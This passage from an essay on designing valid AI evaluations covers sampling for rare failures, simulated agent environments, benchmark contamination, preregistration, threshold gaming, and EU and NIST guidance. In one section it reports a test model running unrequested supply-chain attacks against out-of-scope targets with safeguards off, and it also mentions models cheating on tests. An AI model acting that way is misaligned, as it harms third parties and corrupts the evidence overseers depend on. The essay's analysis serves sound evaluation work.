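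A simulation can miss rare failures because its sample is too small. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a failure this rare would happen about 70 times a week. A developer could oversample the conversations in which it expects failures and then reweight the results, but this works only if it can guess where the failures will occur.

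Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files, networks and other programs. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate tool responses for coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. When the simulator had no extra help, a second model comparing real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. One model's failure to distinguish the runs doesn't guarantee that an agent would cause harm equally often in both.

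### Tested and released configurations

Tests of dangerous capabilities often use a version of the model that the public can't get. In September 2026, TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* described AISI's results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous activity, turned off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

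These rates describe what the models did in one kind of situation without that safeguard. To estimate how often the released product would do the same, we would need two more numbers:

rate in use = share of sessions like the test × attack rate in the test × share of attacks that safeguards miss

If 1 session in 10,000 resembled the test and the safeguards missed 10% of attacks, attacks would succeed in about 3 per million sessions in use. If 1 session in 100 resembled the test and the safeguards missed half the attacks, they would succeed in about 1,460 per million. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, but the published 29.2% is compatible with either. Safeguards that look for malicious requests might also be less effective against these attacks, because the user's request was innocent.

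The rate with safeguards off is more relevant to the risk from someone who steals the model or gets around the classifiers, and it can be used to compare models. Astra's rate was 4.6 times Sol's, which suggests a real difference in behaviour if both ran under the same conditions. But the released Astra could cause fewer attacks than the released Sol if OpenAI gave it stronger safeguards. Running the same tasks with the classifiers on would provide one of the two missing numbers, and records of use could help with the other.

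### What an incident report can establish

One well-documented incident is enough to refute the claim that a system never does something. It may also reveal what made the event possible, such as an agent's permission to delete files. It can't show how often such events happen, because an incident report doesn't include the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that criminals' use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is.

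The number of incident reports depends on how many people use a system, how often it fails, and how likely someone is to notice and report the failure. If reports double in a year while use triples, reports per use fall by a third. If people also became twice as likely to report a failure, the true failure rate fell by two-thirds, although journalists would report that incidents had doubled. A low count is just as ambiguous, because safeguards may have prevented incidents or nobody may have noticed them.

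Developers can search for unreported failures in their own records. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find misbehaviour from how users respond, since some failures appear only across the full range of real use. This should work well for errors that annoy people, but it is less likely to find a convincing false answer, because a user who believes the answer has no reason to object. Checking a random sample of conversations, including those where the user seemed satisfied, would give a better estimate of how often such errors occur.

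## Study designs and reporting rules that reduce the threats

Correcting a biased result takes knowledge that evaluators often lack, so it is usually better to choose a design that avoids the bias. The right design depends on the conclusion they want to draw:

- "This agent resolves half of our support tickets" describes one configuration on one population of tasks. It requires a random sample of those tasks, but no comparison.
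- "Model A is better than model B" requires running both models in the same harnesses, with the same budgets and on the same tasks.
- "Customers get answers sooner because of the agent" is a causal claim about real use, so someone has to decide at random who gets the agent, or when they get it.
- "Nobody could use this model to break into a bank" is a claim about the highest success rate anyone could achieve. No sample of tasks can establish it, and evaluators can only search for successful attacks and report how hard they searched.

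| Threat | Design | Assumption required | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks differ from the real work | Random sampling within task groups | The sampling frame covers the work | Access to records, and people to grade answers | Work outside the frame, and future work |
| A model gets credit for its harness or budget | Cross every model with every harness and budget | The tested harnesses resemble those people will use | The number of runs multiplies | A better harness may exist |
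| Unequal task training | Equal fine-tuning before the test | Fine-tuning removes only differences in preparation | Computing, and permission to train the model | The result describes a model that nobody uses |
| Contamination | Private or newly written tasks | The tasks stay secret, and new ones are as hard as old ones | Constant writing of new tasks | Outsiders can't check the answers |
| Evaluators choose the analysis after seeing results | Fix the plan and decision threshold first | Evaluators disclose every change | Less freedom to adapt | The plan itself may be poor |
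| Scores steer development and release | A final test set that informs neither | Developers don't learn from its results | A second set of tasks | It shares any gaps in the sampling frame |
| Keen users adopt first | Staged release in random order | Early groups don't affect later ones | Some users wait | Unsuitable if the harm could be severe |
| Treatment depends on a score | Compare cases just above and below the threshold | Nobody controls which side a case falls on | Many cases near the threshold | The result may not hold far from the threshold |
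| A factor that nobody can vary | Sensitivity analysis | A defensible limit on the factor's strength | Little | The limit is a judgement |

### Random samples and tasks chosen to find failures

Before paying for any runs, evaluators can compare a written estimand with the sampling frame to see what the result will not cover. They then divide the frame into groups, such as types of ticket, and draw tasks at random from each. This ensures that every group appears, and evaluators can weight the results because they know each task's chance of selection.

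The margin of error also depends on the quantity being estimated. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, the success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a larger margin of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. A difference between two models may therefore be clear on the benchmark but uncertain for the wider population. Even the larger margin doesn't account for the bias in a convenience sample.

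Running a whole benchmark is expensive, so evaluators may run only part of it. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared 14 ways of choosing the part on ten agent benchmarks, using published results for 12 to 101 agents on each. These are the median results for three of the methods with 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks:

| How the evaluator chooses 100 tasks | Failures found | Error in the estimated success rate |
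|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.4 | 3.3 points |
| The hardest, as rated on several factors by a language model | 53.0 | 25.8 points |
| One from each category in turn | 29.0 | 1.8 points |

Choosing hard tasks is a good way to find faults to fix, but it makes the raw success rate far too low. GPT-5.2 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, succeeded on 72.8% of all 500 tasks but only 47% of the 100 that a language model rated hardest. Weighting can't correct this, because the other 400 tasks had no chance of selection.

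An evaluator who wants both failures and a success rate could draw 60 of the 100 hardest tasks at random and 40 of the other 400. GPT-5.2 Codex failed 83 of those 400, or 20.75%, so the evaluator should find about 32 failures among the hard tasks and 8 among the rest. The weighted failure rate would be, on average,

0.2 × 53% + 0.8 × 20.75% = 27.2%

which is correct. The standard error would be about 4.9 points, compared with 4.0 for 100 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. In return for this loss of precision, the evaluator would find about 13 more failures.

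Taking tasks from each category in turn had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. But on USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random sampling. The method samples small categories as often as large ones until they run out, and it takes the longest tasks first. An evaluator can't tell beforehand whether these biases will matter. Drawing at random from each category in proportion to its size avoids them.

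### Crossing models with harnesses and budgets

In a crossed experiment, evaluators run every model in every harness on the same tasks. Here are some invented results:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 57% | 55% |

Model A leads model B by 3 points, 60% to 57%, if each developer picks its own best harness. When both models use the same harness, model A leads by 5 points in harness 2, trails by 7 in harness 1 and trails by 1 on average. A company that already uses harness 1 should therefore prefer model B, but it couldn't learn this from the developers' best scores.

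Adding three token budgets would give 12 conditions. Asgari and colleagues put the cost of running all of SWE-bench Verified at about $225, so 12 full runs would cost about $2,700. Running a random fifth of the tasks in each condition would cost about $540 in total, though large token budgets would raise both figures. Evaluators should mix the order of the runs so that a slow server or an unannounced model update doesn't affect only one condition.

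### Private and newly written tasks

Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has trained on the answers. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST began testing models on datasets that it keeps from developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a private set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI created with NIST's AI centre. Scale says it kept the data private so that people can trust the results.

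Keeping a benchmark's questions private prevents outsiders from finding faulty ones, and audits have found many faults in public benchmarks whose builders had reviewed them carefully. An independent auditor could check a random sample of the private questions. Private questions can also leak during testing, because an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the developer the questions.

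Newly written tasks avoid contamination without having to stay secret permanently, but they may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose a new model scores 80% on an old benchmark and 65% on a new one. An older model, whose training ended before either benchmark existed, scores 50% and 45%. If the difference in difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, it explains 5 points of the new model's 15-point drop. The other 10 could be due to contamination or to training on the old benchmark's kind of task.

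### Plans and tests that nobody can adjust afterwards

If an evaluator can analyse a result in five independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. Publishing a plan beforehand removes the freedom to choose among these analyses after seeing the results. The plan should specify the main outcome, the number of runs, how crashes and refusals will be treated, and the score that will trigger each decision. It should also specify how to score runs in which the model cheats, since that choice greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

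The plan also needs a rule for results whose margin of error includes the threshold. Without one, people who want to launch the model can treat an unclear result as a pass.

Even an honestly run release test makes released models look better than they are. Suppose a developer releases any model that scores at least 60%, and a model has a true success rate of 58% with a standard error of 2.5 points. It will pass about 21% of the time, and its passing scores will average 61.4%. Publishing those scores would overstate its true success rate by 3.4 points on average.

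Tests used in development or release decisions can overstate a model's ability. A final test set avoids this error if nobody uses its results in those decisions. An outside body could hold the tasks, run them once on each released version and publish the score whatever it is. The score would come too late to inform that release, but scores from several releases would show how much the tests used for decisions overstate ability. The outside body would have to replace the tasks from time to time, because developers will try to improve on any published score.

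### A protocol for support tickets

Suppose a firm answered 120,000 written support tickets in English last year and wants to know how many an AI agent could resolve. Before running anything, it writes down this plan:

1. **Estimand:** the share of those tickets that the agent would resolve with its first reply, in the vendor's standard harness, with 200,000 tokens per ticket.
2. **Sample:** 400 tickets, drawn at random within four types in proportion to their numbers.
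3. **Inputs:** the customer's message and the help pages as they were on that date. Later help pages might contain the answer, and so would the reply from the firm's staff.
4. **Comparison:** a second harness, which also lets the agent read the customer's account history, gets the same 400 tickets.
5. **Grading:** staff judge the replies without knowing which harness produced them. Crashes and refusals count as failures. Reviewers also read the logs for improper refunds.
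6. **Decision:** the firm will begin a staged release if the lower end of the 95% interval is above 40%, the rate at which the agent would pay for itself.

These are the results in the standard harness:

| Type of ticket | Tickets drawn | Resolved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | 160 | 112 | 70% |
| Billing | 120 | 54 | 45% |
| Technical faults | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Complaints | 40 | 10 | 25% |
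| All | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The usual formula gives a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. (Sampling within types brings it down to about 2.3, because the mix of types no longer varies by chance.) The interval is roughly 45% to 55%, so the agent passes.

The estimate for complaints is much less precise, with a standard error of about 7 points. If complaints mattered most, the firm could draw 100 tickets of each type instead. The plain average would then be 42.5%, and the firm would have to weight each type by its share of all tickets to recover the 50%. The standard error for complaints would fall to 4.3 points, while the overall standard error would rise only to 2.6 points.

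In the second harness, the agent resolves 216 tickets, or 54%. It resolves 46 tickets that it failed in the standard harness, and fails 30 that it had resolved there. The difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2, so the firm can't be confident that account history helps. With a separate sample of 400 tickets for each harness, the standard error would have been 3.5. The firm still reports the 50% from the standard harness as its main result, because it chose that harness in advance.

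Reviewers find no improper refunds in the standard harness. With 400 tickets, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean 900 improper refunds a year. The firm decides that staff must approve every refund.

The firm might also run each ticket several times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that one agent may fail the same tasks every time, while another with equal accuracy fails different tasks on each run. If the agent always fails the same 200 tickets, the firm may be able to recognise such tickets and send them to staff. Sorting won't help if the agent is equally likely to fail on any ticket.

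The firm's report should state the result with its limits: "The agent resolved 50% of last year's written English tickets with its first reply, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. This result doesn't cover phone calls, other languages, products launched this year or anything that happens after the first reply." If calls and tickets in other languages made up 15% of last year's requests, the success rate on all of last year's requests would be between 42.5% and 57.5%, before allowing for sampling error.

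### Release in random order

Suppose a firm wants to know how customers will react to an AI support agent's replies, which it can't learn from old tickets. It has 12 support teams and randomly selects three more to receive the agent each month. In each of the first three months, it compares the teams that have the agent with those still waiting. Random selection prevents keen teams from choosing to go first, and comparing teams within the same month means that a busy month affects both groups.

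The number of teams limits precision, because tickets within a team tend to have similar results. If each team answers 1,000 tickets a month and the correlation between two tickets from the same team is 0.02, one month's 12,000 tickets provide about as much information as 570 independent ones. Comparing each team with its own earlier results can recover some precision.

An AI developer can release a model to random groups of accounts in the same way. The comparison becomes harder to interpret if the developer fixes faults that early users find, because later groups then receive a different product. Randomizing the order also doesn't make a release safe, so if one bad outcome would be unacceptable, the developer needs good evidence that the model is safe before the first group gets access.

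### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

Suppose the firm later sends replies directly to customers when the agent's confidence score is at least 70, and has staff check the rest. Tickets that score 69 and 70 should be almost alike, apart from the check. If customers reopen 12% of the tickets just above the threshold and 8% of those just below, the check probably prevents about 4 reopened tickets per 100. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The estimate applies to tickets near 70, and the check may prevent far fewer reopened tickets among those that score 95.

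Researchers could in principle use the same design to study the safeguards that a high danger rating triggers, by comparing models that scored just above and just below the threshold. But a developer can deliberately keep a model's score below the threshold. If a "High" rating starts at a 50% success rate on simulated attacks, a developer might stop improving the prompts once the model reaches 49%. Some models just below the threshold would then be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

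One warning sign is a cluster of scores just on the convenient side of a threshold. Suppose 18 models scored between 45% and 50% and only 4 scored between 50% and 55%. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of 50%, the chance of 18 or more falling below it would be about 0.2%. There are few frontier models, however, so researchers could easily miss such a pattern. Independent evaluators who do their own elicitation would make it harder to aim for the convenient side.

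### When no design is possible

Suppose a firm is evaluating an AI agent that it already gave to every team in March. Complaints then fell from 20 to 15 per 1,000 customers, but the firm also repaired a fault in its app that month. If its records show that the fault had caused at most 2 complaints per 1,000 customers, the repair explains at most 2 of the 5 fewer complaints. The agent could account for the other 3, unless something else changed in March.

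This is a simple sensitivity analysis with a limit taken from records. Evaluators without such records can use the omitted-variable bias formula to report how strong the missing factor would have to be to change the conclusion, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose systemic risks. It defines rigorous evaluations as those that are internally valid, externally valid, and reproducible. Internal validity means the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and "free from methodological shortcomings that could undermine the results". External validity means the results are suitable for use as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

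The Code lists ways of demonstrating internal validity, including large samples, controls for confounding variables, repeated runs under different conditions and close inspection of the model's actions. A developer "may" use these methods, so they are examples and not a minimum. For external validity, the examples are documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world. An honest description of a large difference might therefore help a developer demonstrate external validity, even if nobody has measured how much the difference matters. Neither definition mentions a target population or a sampling frame.

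The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a requirement that elicitation match both what likely misusers could achieve and how people will normally use the model. These can require very different configurations, so one score will rarely cover both.

The Code also contains a threshold that developers could aim for. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than a safe reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers don't need independent external evaluators for a model they have already shown to be comparably safe. A low score can therefore save a developer time and scrutiny. The Code guards against this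 by requiring a wide safety margin and no known differences that would materially increase the risk, but the developer assesses whether the model meets these requirements.

The experts who led the drafting of the Code call it a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website. The Act's obligations are binding, but a developer can meet them another way. One of the Code's suggestions for demonstrating reproducibility is to give data and code securely to the EU's AI Office, which wouldn't help outside researchers check a result.

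### NIST's documents and Evaluation Cards

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft's voluntary practices cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A comment by Princeton researchers says that the draft's principles for test design include external validity and that its practices include reporting qualified claims. The comment quotes the draft's warning that differences in prompts and task conditions "may introduce random or systematic variations". The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

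A July 2026 draft from NIST on AI documentation uses the word "shall", but only organisations that choose to claim conformity have to comply. Another draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives. International guidance has a larger gap on validity, because NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network, leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

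In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common record for published results that covers validity, contamination, held-out data and preregistered plans. They call it a "permissive reporting standard rather than a prescriptive checklist", and evaluators can leave any field empty. The preregistered plans stay in separate registration systems, so readers have to follow a link to check whether evaluators kept to them.

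Reuel and colleagues also applied the cards to about 100,000 existing results. About 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some settings may be missing because the automatic collection failed to find them, but the disagreements suggest that undocumented differences in set-up are common.

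A complete card can still describe a badly chosen sample. Judging by their definitions and summaries, none of these schemes requires evaluators to forecast a rate in real use and later publish how far off the forecast was. OpenAI's simulated deployments show that a developer can do this for common kinds of misbehaviour.

### Tight control and realism

Evaluators often have to choose between a large, tidy test and a small, realistic one. Suppose a vendor offers the firm a benchmark of 5,000 standard tickets with a standard error of 0.7 points, while the firm's own sample of 400 has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the vendor's tickets are easier and raise the score by 10 points, the benchmark's typical error is √(10² + 0.7²), or about 10 points. The benchmark is more accurate than the firm's sample only if its bias is below about 2.4 points, and the firm can't know that without testing some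 of its own tickets.

A study can be both controlled and realistic. The firm, for example, compared two harnesses under identical conditions using real tickets. This is harder when people and live systems respond to the agent. Customers reply, staff change their habits and the vendor updates the model, so a realistic trial takes longer and the treatment it measures is less stable.

Decision-makers can reasonably accept more uncertainty about what caused a result when a mistake is easy to reverse. A firm can switch off a poor AI support agent after a month, so it should move to a small live trial early. A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and nobody can run a realistic trial of a deadly attack. For those decisions, evaluators must rely more on controlled tests with generous budgets and strong elicitation. They can add realistic features one at a time, such as active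 defenders or incomplete information, and measure how much each one changes the result.
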